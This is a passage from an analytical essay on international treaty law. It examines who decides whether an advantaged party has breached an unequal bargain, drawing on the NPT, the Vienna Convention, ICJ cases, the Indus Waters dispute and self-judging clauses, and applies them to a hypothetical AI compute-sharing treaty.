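# Who decides that an advantaged treaty party has failed to perform

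## What has to be decided, and why does it matter who decides it?

Some treaties are exchanges between unequal groups of states. One group, the restrained parties, accepts tight limits on what it may build, produce or acquire. The other group, the advantaged parties, keeps a capability or privilege that the restrained parties go without, and in return owes them aid, technology or access. Governments have made such treaties on nuclear weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and biological diversity, and several authors now propose one for artificial intelligence.

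If an advantaged party delivers less than it promised, restrained parties may want to stop observing their limits until deliveries resume. Someone then has to decide whether the advantaged party has failed to perform. That could be the complaining state, all the parties together, a panel of experts or a court. The choice matters because the states involved are rarely neutral. An advantaged party has a reason to overlook its own failure, and a restrained party that wants to escape its limits has a reason to see a failure that hasn't happened.

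### The bargain

The best-known case is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them (Article II) and accept safeguards, which are checks run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (Article III). The states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons for the time being. In return, the parties commit to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy (Article IV) and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament (Article VI).

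The restraint is much easier to check than the benefits. Inspectors can look for nuclear material that has gone missing from a power programme. It is harder to tell when an exchange is no longer the fullest possible, and no inspectorate has the job of finding out. The treaty provides only for conferences every five years, where the parties review how the whole treaty is working.

Under paragraph 4 of *Article 20. Financial Resources* of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" whether developed countries carry out theirs on money and technology transfer. This can be read as a legal condition or as a prediction that poor countries will do less without funding. The article also does not specify who decides whether developed countries have fallen short, so a developing country that invokes the paragraph and a donor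 that rejects the complaint can each continue to believe it is right.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper, use game theory to offer an explanation of why an advantaged party would keep a promise that nobody can force it to keep. In their model, a leader and a laggard compete for a powerful and risky technology. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and the laggard stays out of one kind of research. The leader keeps sharing because the laggard threatens to resume racing if it stops, not because a court enforces the deal. Simple payments often fail because a leader that gets far enough ahead no longer fears the laggard and stops paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal at the outset. Shared knowledge stays with the laggard, so its threat remains credible. When the rewards of winning are high, the deal works only if the gap between the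 two is neither too large nor too small.

So the freedom to stop holding back helps make the bargain stable. But the model has only two players, each reacting to what it sees the other do, and neither needs an official finding. In a treaty with dozens of parties, a state that resumes racing endangers others that had no part in the quarrel, and they will want a say in judging whether its complaint is true.

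The same trade appears in writing on AI. The foundation ICT4Peace (2026) argues that no binding regime on extreme AI risks will win broad support unless access is part of the same bargain. Oxford's *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* links technology transfer to the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the nuclear treaty as a model for controlling advanced chips. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn that leading AI states could renege, and that countries that had planned around the promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than before. They conclude that commitment and accountability mechanisms "will likely be needed".

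### An invented agreement with 60 parties

No AI treaty of this kind exists as of December 2026. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi ended with a plan to continue a dialogue but no binding agreement. In November, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that a five-year cycle of talks on AI safety had brought no progress (*Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*, 2026). The example used here is therefore an invented agreement.

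The treaty has 60 parties. Five of them, the frontier states, may train the most capable AI models, and they owe the others a stated amount of computing access, meaning time on the specialised chips that train and run such models. The other 55 accept limits on what they train. Fifteen of these depend on a frontier state and tend to vote with it, and the remaining 40 have no such tie. One frontier state then delivers 40% of the access it promised, while the other four deliver in full.

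Five frontier states is, if anything, a high count. Dennis and colleagues counted mainly the United States and China as of January 2025, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity under American control, 15% under Chinese control and 5% under European Union control. It also warns that states which adopt foreign AI systems risk dependency and coercion, and the 15 are in roughly that position.

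The example assumes the 40% figure is true, but real parties would dispute it. The frontier state might count hours it offered but nobody used, blame a chip shortage, or argue that some recipients had not met the security conditions for access.

### Suspension, withdrawal and termination

A restrained party that has lost patience could seek any of three results. Each has different consequences under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the general code for treaties that states adopted in 1969 (reprinted in the British foreign ministry's treaty series, FCDO 1980).

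Suspension temporarily halts some or all of a party's obligations while it remains a party. Under Article 72 of the Vienna Convention, the states concerned need not perform towards each other while the suspension lasts, but their legal relations otherwise continue. They must also refrain from acts "tending to obstruct the resumption" of the treaty. A restrained party that suspended its training limits would therefore keep its seat at meetings and its claim to the missing access. The duty not to obstruct resumption is hard to reconcile with AI development, because a state can halt a training run when deliveries recover but will still have the models it has finished by then and what its engineers have learned.

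Withdrawal means leaving the treaty altogether. The NPT allows it on three months' notice and has no clause on suspension. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention lets a state leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Withdrawal ends the state's future obligations and benefits under the treaty, but not rights that had already arisen. It is therefore a poor remedy for a restrained party that wants its computing hours.

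Termination ends the treaty for everyone, either on the treaty's own terms or by the consent of all parties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, would keep its limits in place until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for voiding the treaty entirely. Ending the agreement for all 60 states would be a drastic response to one state's missed deliveries. Suspension fits the complaint because it puts pressure on the frontier state and leaves the bargain in place for when that state delivers.

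### Five decisions

"Who decides?" runs together five decisions, and negotiators can give each of them to a different actor.

Someone has to decide whether the frontier state failed to perform. This partly requires measurement, and the frontier state has more of the evidence because it runs the data centres. Recipients know how many hours they received, but the frontier state knows why they didn't receive the rest. Deciding also requires interpreting the promise. If the frontier state promised access "subject to availability", providing 40% of the hours in a year when chips were scarce might count as full performance.

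A failure may still be too small to justify suspension. Under the law of treaties, the breach must be material, which the Vienna Convention defines as a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. As worded, this test depends on how important the provision is and does not specify how large the shortfall must be. In the example, the first question would be whether computing access is essential to an agreement whose main aim is safety. The 55 would say that they joined for it, while the frontier state would call it a side payment. Negotiators could avoid this argument by setting a numerical threshold, such as any delivery below half of the promised amount, but that would give the frontier state a reason to deliver only 51%.

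The parties must also decide how to respond to a failure. A restrained party might be allowed to drop all its limits or only the lower ones, and this might apply to every restrained party or only to those that did not receive what they were owed. Training limits are especially difficult because a state cannot resume training towards one country alone. If it builds a dangerous model, the four frontier states that delivered in full bear the risk along with the one that did not. The restrained parties cannot respond in kind either, because they have no computing access to withhold, and a country that has kept to its limits for three years cannot recover that time. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that drafts rules of international law, noted a related problem in its commentary on countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that an injured state uses to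 press a wrongdoer to comply. It wrote that the injured state "may already have performed its side of the bargain".

Some rule has to apply while the claim is pending. If the complaining state must keep to its limits, the frontier state gains from every month of delay. If it may drop them on filing a complaint, it can gain time for a training run just by making an allegation. Interim protection is a compromise under which the complaining state faces no penalties until its claim is decided. The choice of rule matters because AI development is fast. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre that Finke cites took around four months, which is less time than many international bodies leave between meetings.

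The last decision is when the suspension ends. The frontier state may restore deliveries to 100% and consider the matter closed, while the restrained parties want the arrears too. If the suspending state alone decides, it can prolong a temporary suspension until it is close to withdrawal, while keeping its rights as a member. If the frontier state alone decides, it could end the suspension after only a token delivery.

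The table gives one possible allocation for the invented agreement.

| Decision | Question in the 60-party example | Possible holder |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Does delivering 40% break the promise? | A panel of technical experts |
| Seriousness | Is the breach grave enough for suspension? | All the parties, by vote |
| Response | Which limits may lapse, and for whom? | The negotiators, who fix the answer in the treaty |
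| Interim | Do the limits bind a complaining state while it waits? | No one; a fixed rule applies automatically |
| Ending | Have deliveries recovered enough? | The suspending state, subject to review by the panel |

Existing treaties separate making or proving a complaint from deciding the response. The International Law Commission observed that, at the World Trade Organization, a state that has proved a breach still needs authorisation to retaliate. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, a developing country raises the complaint itself, and the parties together decide how to respond.

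If these decisions are divided badly, even a sound finding can have no effect. Suppose the experts report within weeks that the frontier state broke its promise, but any response needs the consent of every party. The frontier state can accept the report and still veto the suspension. A restrained party can also exploit a gap in the rules. If it has to prove a failure before it can begin a suspension, but nobody else has the power to end one, a single bad year of deliveries could free it from its limits permanently.

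### Two ways to get it wrong

A blocked claim is a well-founded claim of non-performance that the procedure fails to recognise. In the example, the frontier state that delivered 40% gains most, because it keeps the computing time it withheld and still benefits from the restraint of 55 other states. The other four frontier states also gain, because they learn that short delivery carries no penalty. The 15 dependent states may lose computing hours, but they avoid a public quarrel with a patron. The remaining 40 states lose most clearly, because they go on holding back in return for less than was agreed.

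A pretextual claim is a false claim of non-performance that a state makes to escape an obligation. Even if the fifth frontier state had delivered in full like the rest, a restrained party could allege a shortfall in order to train a model above its limit. That party would gain, and every other party would bear the added risk, including the 54 restrained parties still keeping to their limits. Advantaged parties can use pretexts too. A frontier state that wanted its chips back could accuse the recipients of cheating. The International Law Commission warned that countermeasures, like other forms of self-help, are open to abuse, and that inequality between states makes this worse. It kept countermeasures legally separate from the suspension of treaties, but the same concern applies to suspension.

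An unfounded claim is not always pretextual, since a state may honestly misread the delivery figures. A claim about a real failure is not pretextual either, even if the motive for making it is selfish. If a restrained party has wanted to exceed its limits for years and seizes on the 40%, its complaint is still true, and a procedure that rejects it for bad faith blocks a well-founded claim.

A suspension would also be worth more to some of the 55 than to others. A state with no large data centres gains little from permission to train a frontier model, and its threat to do so puts no pressure on the frontier state. It may get more from an official finding that the frontier state broke its promise, which it can use to press for the missing hours. Stafford and Trager's bargain rests on a threat that only the few restrained parties close enough to the frontier to race can make. Those states also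 have the strongest motive to invent a failure, so the other parties have most reason to check complaints from the states best able to make an advantaged party perform.

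## Who decides when the treaty says nothing?

If the negotiators of the 60-party agreement wrote no rule on broken promises, the general law of treaties would apply. Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out which states may respond to a material breach, and Articles 65 to 68 give the steps they must take first. None of these articles names anyone to decide whether a breach has happened.

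### Who may respond to a breach

If one state commits a material breach of a two-state treaty, the other may invoke the breach as a ground for suspending or ending the treaty. Article 60 provides three routes for treaties with more parties.

If the other parties agree unanimously, they may suspend all or part of the treaty, or terminate it, either towards the defaulting state alone or among all parties. The defaulting state has no vote, so in the example, the frontier state that delivered 40% of its promised computing access could not veto the response. But all 59 other parties would have to agree, including four frontier states that may dislike the precedent and 15 states that depend on a frontier state. Restrained parties are still better off than under Article 57, which allows suspension by consent but requires the defaulting state's consent too.

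A party "specially affected" by the breach can, on its own, suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulter. A restrained party that received 40% of its hours could fairly claim to be specially affected, but if all 55 restrained parties lost the same share, the defaulter could answer that none of them was. Even if the restrained party won that argument, it would gain little, because it owes its training limits to all 59 other parties and cannot lift them towards only one. It could suspend only obligations it owes to the defaulter alone, and in the example it has none.

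Any party except the defaulter may also suspend the treaty "with respect to itself", and so towards everyone, but only if the treaty is of such a character that a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party" as regards further performance. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, because if one party secretly rearms, the others cannot safely stay disarmed while they seek unanimity. A shortfall in computing hours puts nobody in immediate danger, and if the five frontier states promised equal amounts, the restrained parties still received 88% of the total. A restrained party could reply that it accepted restraint in return for access, so once one frontier state stops delivering, no party can count on the others to hold back. That argument is reasonable, but the party would have to show that the breach radically changes the position of every party,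 including four frontier states that had no claim to any hours.

The radical-change route is therefore the only way a restrained party could lift its training limits without anyone's agreement, but it is a poor fit for a complaint about missing benefits. It would be a much better fit if a restrained party secretly trained a dangerous model. Each frontier state could then plausibly invoke the change in everyone's position and stop delivering access.

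Under Article 45, a restrained party can also lose the right to invoke a breach if it knows about the breach and carries on as if it accepted the treaty's continued operation. A government that tolerated short deliveries for three years to avoid a dispute might no longer be able to invoke them as a breach.

Negotiators can avoid these problems by writing their own rules on breach into the treaty, because those rules take precedence under Article 60(4) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Some treaties expressly let each state judge for itself whether another party has breached. Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol gives developing countries a special procedure for complaints about missing aid.

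### A procedure that can end without a decision

A state that invokes a breach must first notify the other parties in writing of the measure it proposes and its reasons. The table shows how a contested claim moves through the procedure, assuming that the objection arrives at the end of the three-month waiting period and that everyone uses all the time allowed for later steps.

| Month | Step | Result |
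|---|---|---|
| 0 | The other parties receive the notice | The waiting period begins |
| 3 | The waiting period ends | Without an objection, the state may suspend |
| 3 | A party objects | The parties must seek a peaceful settlement |
| 15 | Twelve months pass without a solution | Either side may ask the UN Secretary-General for conciliation |
| 19 | Five conciliators are in place | They hear both sides |
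| 31 | The conciliators report | Their report is only a recommendation |

If nobody objects, the state can go ahead with the suspension without anyone examining its claim. It only has to send a formal instrument, normally signed by its head of state, head of government or foreign minister. If somebody objects, the parties turn to the methods in Article 33 of the UN Charter, which include negotiation, mediation, arbitration and courts. None of these is compulsory, so the parties can negotiate for the whole year without reaching a settlement. Article 66 of the Vienna Convention sends disputes to the International Court of Justice only when they concern peremptory norms, the few rules of international law that no treaty may override. A dispute about breach goes to conciliation, and either side can reject the conciliators' findings.

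Any party may object, including the defaulter. The frontier state has no vote when the other 59 act together, but if a restrained party acts alone, the frontier state can delay it with a written objection. Unanimous action may avoid this problem, because Article 65 applies to a party that "invokes" a ground for suspension, and Article 60 uses that word for states acting individually but not for the unanimous agreement of the others.

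The articles leave open what a party seeking suspension may do when conciliation has failed. They expressly permit suspension if no one objects, which suggests that an objection blocks it. But if the block never expired, any defaulting party could prevent suspension permanently by objecting. In its 1966 commentary on the draft, before the Vienna conference added conciliation, the International Law Commission left each government to judge a deadlocked dispute for itself, in good faith. On that reading, the claimant can still decide the matter itself, but only after two and a half years.

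A state may also shorten the waiting period in cases of "special urgency", a term the Convention does not define. Under paragraph 5 of Article 65, a state that never gave notice may still do so when another party demands performance or accuses it of a violation. A restrained party could therefore exceed its limits in secret and complain about the missing hours only after someone noticed. Article 68 lets a state revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect, so a state can use notice as a bargaining threat.

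Conciliation would probably not be available between the leading AI powers. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, and China joined with a reservation to Article 66. Much of Article 60 binds both countries as customary law, but the duty to go to conciliation does not.

### The Commission's argument of 1963

The lawyers who drafted these articles knew that states might abuse them. Humphrey Waldock, a British lawyer, prepared the drafts as the International Law Commission's special rapporteur. In *Second report on the law of treaties*, Waldock (1963) warned of a state "constituting itself the judge of the validity of its own assertion". He thought states had always used such claims as pretexts to escape inconvenient treaties. He also feared that a state might take no action on a real breach for years, then bring it up when it wanted to leave for different reasons, an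 abuse that Article 45 now limits. His main remedy was to tie the right to a procedure, and he called the drafting "delicate" because governments would have to accept the result.

The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 692nd meeting* (1963) shows how far the members disagreed about that remedy. Herbert Briggs, an American, objected that Waldock's safeguards fell well short of sending the question to the International Court. He would have let the injured state suspend the treaty only while a court decided the case. If governments would not accept that, he preferred, without enthusiasm, to leave the matter to existing practice rather than create a new right of unilateral repudiation. Abdul Hakim Tabibi of Afghanistan blamed the whole difficulty on the lack of any machinery for determining whether a breach had occurred, and wanted the parties to each treaty to set up their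 own.

Mustafa Kamil Yasseen of Iraq answered that the Commission had already written rules on fraud and coercion without insisting on compulsory courts. He argued that states avoided courts partly because the law was vague, so refusing to write the law until they accepted courts would hold up its development. Shabtai Rosenne of Israel doubted that a judge could settle every dispute of this kind. A provision might matter greatly to one party and little to the others, and he could not see how an outsider would rule on such a subjective question. He still wanted some control by a third party, political or judicial.

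Briggs's proposal would have given a restrained party immediate relief and let the frontier state contest the claim in court. It would work only if the parties could obtain a judgment, because otherwise a suspension "pending" one would never end. Like the proposal, the final Convention lets a single party to a multilateral treaty invoke a breach only to suspend the treaty, not to terminate it, but it does not require a court to rule on the breach.

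The meeting's chairman, Eduardo Jiménez de Aréchaga of Uruguay, distinguished two kinds of multilateral treaty. If the treaty is an exchange of concessions, he thought, an injured party should have the same rights as in a treaty between two states. If it lays down general rules, one state's breach should not free others to disregard them. In either case, he thought, the parties that had kept their word should go on observing the treaty among themselves. An AI agreement would be both kinds at once, because the promise of access is a concession to the restrained parties, while the training limits protect everyone.

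### Acting at one's own risk

A restrained party that cannot suspend the treaty might break it openly and defend the breach as a countermeasure. The obligation stays in force, but the party claims an excuse for not performing it. It can do this without anyone's permission, but according to the International Law Commission's commentary of 2001, a state that acts on its own assessment does so at its own risk. If a court later finds that the frontier state delivered in full, the excuse fails and the restrained party has violated the treaty.

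The Commission sets strict conditions on countermeasures. The injured state must first call on the wrongdoer to comply and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. It may act only to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance. The measure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and a training run is hard to reverse. The measure must also stop if the wrongful act has ended and the dispute is before a court that can give a binding decision. Finally, a countermeasure excuses non-performance only towards the wrongdoer, so a restrained party that exceeded its limits would still be breaking its promise to the other 58 parties, which did nothing wrong.

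An older and more limited argument is the *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, the principle that a party need not perform while the other side withholds its own performance of the same exchange. According to the International Law Commission's records, Milan Bartoš of Yugoslavia defended a version of it in 1963. He reasoned from *do ut des*, "I give so that you may give", and concluded that a party could withhold whatever the other side was withholding until they reached a settlement.

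This would appeal to a restrained party because nobody has to vote, and the party might not need to wait three months or prove that the breach was material. The same features make it easy to abuse, since the state that stops performing also decides whether the other side stopped first. It also works best when the two promises match, as when two countries open their airports to each other. Computing access and training limits do not match, and different groups of states owe them to one another.

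### Four cases before the International Court

The International Court of Justice has never approved the view that a state is the final judge of its own complaint. Its cases also show that much depends on whether anyone can bring the dispute to a judge.

The *Namibia* advisory opinion of 1971 is the most helpful to states that want to decide collectively. South Africa governed Namibia under a League of Nations mandate, which the UN General Assembly ended in 1966 by 114 votes to 2 because of South Africa's breaches. Opponents argued that this needed South Africa's agreement and that a political body could not make a judicial finding. The Court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that ending a mandate for breach does not require the wrongdoer's consent, and that barring political organs from acting would leave fundamental breaches without a remedy. Eight years earlier, Bartoš had warned that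 letting a non-judicial body find a breach meant "moving from law into politics". The General Assembly had inherited the League's supervision of the mandate, so the opinion does not give every meeting of treaty parties the same power. The parties to an AI agreement would need to write it into the text.

India barred Pakistani aircraft from its airspace in 1971, after hijackers took an Indian plane to Lahore, and Pakistan complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). India replied that the aviation treaties were no longer in operation between the two countries, so the Council had nothing to decide. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in the ICAO Council appeal of 1972. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025) quotes the judgment, which held that "a merely unilateral suspension"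 cannot disable a clause whose purpose may be to test whether the suspension is valid. Otherwise a state could escape any tribunal by announcing that the treaty had lapsed. The International Court of Justice did not decide whether India had good grounds for the suspension. Neither did the Council, because the two countries dropped the case in 1976.

*Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997) concerned a treaty between Hungary and Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and pleaded ecological necessity. Czechoslovakia began to build its own works to divert the river, and in May 1992 Hungary gave six days' notice that it was terminating the treaty. The Court held that a state pleading necessity is "not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions. It also found that Czechoslovakia violated the treaty only when it diverted the water in October 1992. Its earlier construction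 was lawful, so Hungary's notice was premature. The Court rejected the diversion as a countermeasure because it was disproportionate. The treaty remained in force even though both states had broken it. By the same reasoning, a restrained party that saw a frontier state signing away its spare chips would have to wait for the missed delivery before it could act on the breach.

Greece lost a similar argument in 2011 against the country now called North Macedonia. Under an interim accord of 1995, Greece had promised not to object if its neighbour joined international organisations under a provisional name, but in 2008 it objected to the country's entry into NATO. Greece argued in the alternative that its neighbour's own breaches excused the objection under the *exceptio*, Article 60 or the law of countermeasures. The Court found only one breach, an army unit's use of a prohibited symbol, which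 had ended in 2004. It held that the breach was not material and that Greece had not shown that its 2008 objection was a response to it. Greece therefore failed even on its own account of the *exceptio*, and the Court did not decide whether the doctrine is still part of international law. Judge Bruno Simma wrote separately that the Vienna Convention leaves no room for it.

The Court heard these cases because the Security Council asked for the *Namibia* opinion, the aviation treaties and the interim accord provided for the Court's jurisdiction, and Hungary and Slovakia agreed to submit their dispute. An AI treaty without a jurisdiction clause would give a restrained party no comparable access. The Court was also slow by the standards of AI development. It ruled more than five years after Hungary's notice and more than three and a half years after Greece's objection.

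### India and the Indus Waters Treaty

The Indus dispute shows what happens when a treaty does provide a tribunal and a powerful state ignores it. India and Pakistan signed the treaty in 1960. It gives India the use of three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water of three western ones, on which India may build hydroelectric plants within strict limits. Because India lies upstream, it has control over water that Pakistan needs, much as a frontier state would have control over other states' access to computing.

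On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in India-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India announced that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance with immediate effect" until Pakistan gave up support for cross-border terrorism. Its formal letter also cited population change, the need for clean energy and Pakistan's alleged refusal to renegotiate. India did not call this a suspension or invoke the Vienna Convention. Neither country is a party to that convention, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026). Pakistan replied that "abeyance" has no meaning in the law of treaties. It invited India to take its accusations to the treaty's own dispute procedure and offered to help set up a tribunal urgently.

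A Court of Arbitration under the treaty was already hearing Pakistan's 2016 complaint about the design of Indian dams. In a June 2025 ruling published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, it held that India's announcement did not affect the tribunal's competence. The treaty gives the tribunal the power to decide that question, and the answer depended on the position on the day Pakistan filed its request. The tribunal relied on the ICAO Council judgment, which India had lost to Pakistan in 1972. It left open whether India had any justification for suspending the treaty.

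The tribunal answered that question in a unanimous award on 31 August 2026, according to ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026). India had sent no pleadings, so the tribunal examined its public statements instead. The tribunal held that Pakistan could not have committed a material breach by declining to negotiate amendments, because the treaty contains no duty to do so, and the record showed that Pakistan had been willing to talk. Pakistan's objections to Indian dams were not a breach either, since the treaty provides for them. Even if Pakistan had sponsored terrorism, that would not have breached a treaty confined to the use of the rivers. The tribunal also rejected changed circumstances, armed conflict and countermeasures as justifications, and found that the treaty remained fully in force.

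The reasoning on terrorism matches that in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, where the Court held that only a breach of the treaty itself can justify ending it. Under an AI agreement, a frontier state could not lawfully cut off computing access because of an unrelated border war, and a restrained party could not lift its limits because of unrelated sanctions.

The tribunal also ordered India not to pour concrete for two key structures of the Ratle hydroelectric plant above certain levels until 90 days after a neutral expert rules on the plant's design. ThePrint reports that the decision is expected in July 2027. Under its schedule, India would have poured most of the concrete before then, and removing it would be very difficult and costly.

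India rejected the award and says that the abeyance continues. It regards the tribunal as illegally constituted, and its foreign ministry declared that the rulings would have no effect on its projects, according to The Hitavada's *India rejects IWT ‘award’ by ‘illegal’ Court of Arbitration* (2026). An article in the Jamaica Gleaner goes further and uses Article 60 against Pakistan, arguing that Pakistan's unilateral move to set up the tribunal was itself a violation. The tribunal answers that India consented in 1960 to let such a court rule on its own competence. If India could overrule it on that point, any party could avoid an unwelcome judgment by disputing the judge's appointment.

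By September 2026 India and Pakistan were acting on opposite views of whether the treaty was in operation. Krishnan (2026), in *India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters*, quotes the analyst Shanthie Mariet D'Souza, who sees no enforceable constraint on India and expects nothing to change materially. Ayesha Siddiqa of King's College London agrees that the award may be impossible to implement but thinks it gives Pakistan "a moral edge" and makes India's position harder to justify abroad. For now, engineering limits India more than the award does, because India lacks the large dams and canals it would need to hold back the western rivers. Krishnan reports that these would take years or decades to build. A state that already had the chips would face no such delay if it suspended its AI training limits.

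## What happens when each state may judge for itself?

Negotiators can let the complaining state decide by writing what lawyers call a self-judging clause. Suppose the 60-party agreement let a restrained party suspend its training limits "if an advantaged party has failed to deliver". Whether the advantaged party had failed would be a question of fact that any court with jurisdiction could answer. A self-judging version would read "if the restrained party considers that an advantaged party has failed to deliver". A court would then have much less to decide, because the restrained party's own opinion would be part of the test.

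### The words that move the decision

*If the State Considers* (Schill and Briese, 2009), a study of such clauses across international law, gives "considers", "determines" and "in the state's opinion" as the usual wording. "Decides" and "deems" have the same effect. International courts rarely read this discretion into a treaty that lacks such words. When Nicaragua sued the United States, the American government relied on a treaty that allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. In its 1986 judgment, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that it could decide for itself whether the measures were necessary. It contrasted that treaty with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose Article XXI protects action that a state "considers necessary".

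After Argentina's financial crisis of 2001–2002, foreign investors sued it under an investment treaty with the United States. Argentina made a similar argument, that it alone could decide whether its emergency measures were necessary, and lost several times. The tribunals answered that states that want such a power must say so expressly. Many governments now do. *Self-Judging Security Exception Clause as a Kind of Carte Blanche* (2022) cites a United Nations database that lists 148 investment agreements since 2005 with a self-judging security clause.

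The table compares three well-known clauses. The third comes from the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, a political agreement that its participants never signed as a treaty.

| Clause | What the state judges for itself | What it may then do | Limits in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATT Article XXI(b) | Whether a measure is necessary to protect its essential security interests | Set aside a trade obligation and remain a member | The measure must concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or come in time of war or another international emergency |
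| NPT Article X | Whether extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests | Withdraw | The events must relate to the treaty's subject, and the state must give three months' notice with reasons |
| Iran deal, paragraph 36 | Whether an unresolved complaint amounts to significant non-performance | Stop performing some or all of its commitments | The state must first take its complaint through a procedure of about 35 days |

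Only paragraph 36 deals directly with broken promises. A restrained party could use Article XXI to respond to a shortfall in aid only if it could also point to a security emergency. It might argue under Article X of the NPT that the collapse of nuclear cooperation was an extraordinary event, but that article allows only withdrawal from the treaty.

North Korea's use of Article X of the NPT shows how much a duty to give reasons can achieve. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, and Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States questioned whether its reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty. The Security Council urged it to reconsider. After intensive talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. Schill and Briese conclude that the restraints on North Korea were mainly political. Those restraints lasted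 until January 2003, when North Korea announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice period in 1993. It tested a nuclear device in 2006, and the NPT's parties have never agreed on whether it is still a member.

### What a court can still review

Schill and Briese argue that a self-judging clause changes the standard a court applies but leaves its jurisdiction intact, unless the text clearly bars review. The court may not replace the state's judgement with its own, but it may ask whether the state acted in good faith. States that invoke these clauses often argue instead that no court may review their decisions.

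Schill and Briese distinguish self-judging clauses from deference, the restraint that courts often show on sensitive subjects. A court that defers chooses to do so and may review the next case more closely. Under a self-judging clause, the discretion belongs to the state, and a court that overrode it would exceed its powers. But that discretion has limits, and someone must be able to determine them. Schill and Briese add that courts normally decide the extent of their own jurisdiction, that nobody should be the judge in their own cause, and that a promise means little if the state that made it can cancel it without scrutiny.

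France had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction except over domestic matters, and had reserved the right to decide which matters were domestic. In 1957 Hersch Lauterpacht, a British judge at the Court, thought that a state which alone determines the extent of its obligation has undertaken no obligation. Schill and Briese reply that France wrote its reservation alone, whereas the parties to a treaty agree to its self-judging clauses together. Their agreement makes such a clause valid, but it does not bind the state any more firmly.

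Good faith is a vague test, and Schill and Briese consider several ways to make it more exact. One is to require the other side to prove bad faith. They object that, in security disputes, the state invoking the clause usually holds the evidence, so nobody else could prove bad faith. This objection is weaker when a restrained party invokes the clause and claims it did not receive computing access, because the frontier state holds most of the evidence. A second way is to ask whether the response was proportionate. Schill and Briese prefer a third, borrowed from national courts that review government agencies. Judges would ask whether the state used its power for the intended purpose and ignored irrelevant considerations.

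### A French judge's file

The ICJ first applied an express self-judging clause in *Djibouti v. France*. Bernard Borrel, a French judge working for Djibouti's justice ministry, died in suspicious circumstances in 1995. In 2004 Djibouti used a 1986 treaty on criminal investigations to request France's file on his death. The treaty let either country refuse a request if it "considers" that compliance would harm its security or other essential interests. A French investigating judge refused because the file contained intelligence documents.

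In *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), the ICJ held that France had "a very considerable discretion" to refuse Djibouti's request for a case file, but still had to act in good faith. France therefore had to show that its reasons were among those the treaty allowed. The Court found that they were, although it could not tell from the French judge's decision why she had been unable to send part of the file. It also found that France had broken a separate duty to give Djibouti reasons, since the French ambassador had written only that France regretted being unable to comply. France could still rely on the exception, because the treaty did not make it conditional on giving reasons.

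This outcome supports Schill and Briese on jurisdiction, but the Court's review was very light. They point out that a state could win by giving one acceptable reason, even if it had acted for another. Keith, in *Declaration of Judge Keith*, agreed that the Court could examine the reasons but called this power "very limited". He applied a stricter test and thought France had failed it because the French judge had relied on irrelevant considerations and had not considered sending part of the file, even though the defence ministry did not oppose that.

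Under the majority's test, a restrained party that lifted its training limits because of a border dispute would lose, but one that exaggerated a shortfall might win, because its stated reason would be of the right kind. The Court would have to examine the delivery figures to catch the exaggeration, and it did not examine the French intelligence documents.

France also chose to let the Court hear the case. According to the ICJ's official summary, *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters (Djibouti v. France)* (2008), Djibouti filed its application in January 2006 without France's consent, and the Court took no action until France agreed that summer.

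### Russia's transit bans

World Trade Organization (WTO) members can bring a complaint without the other side's consent to each case. In September 2016 Ukraine challenged Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory to reach Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia invoked Article XXI and argued that invoking it was enough to deprive the panel of jurisdiction. According to the WTO's *Russia* (2019), 17 other members joined as third parties. The panel's report, published in April 2019, was the first ruling on an article that governments had drafted more than 70 years earlier.

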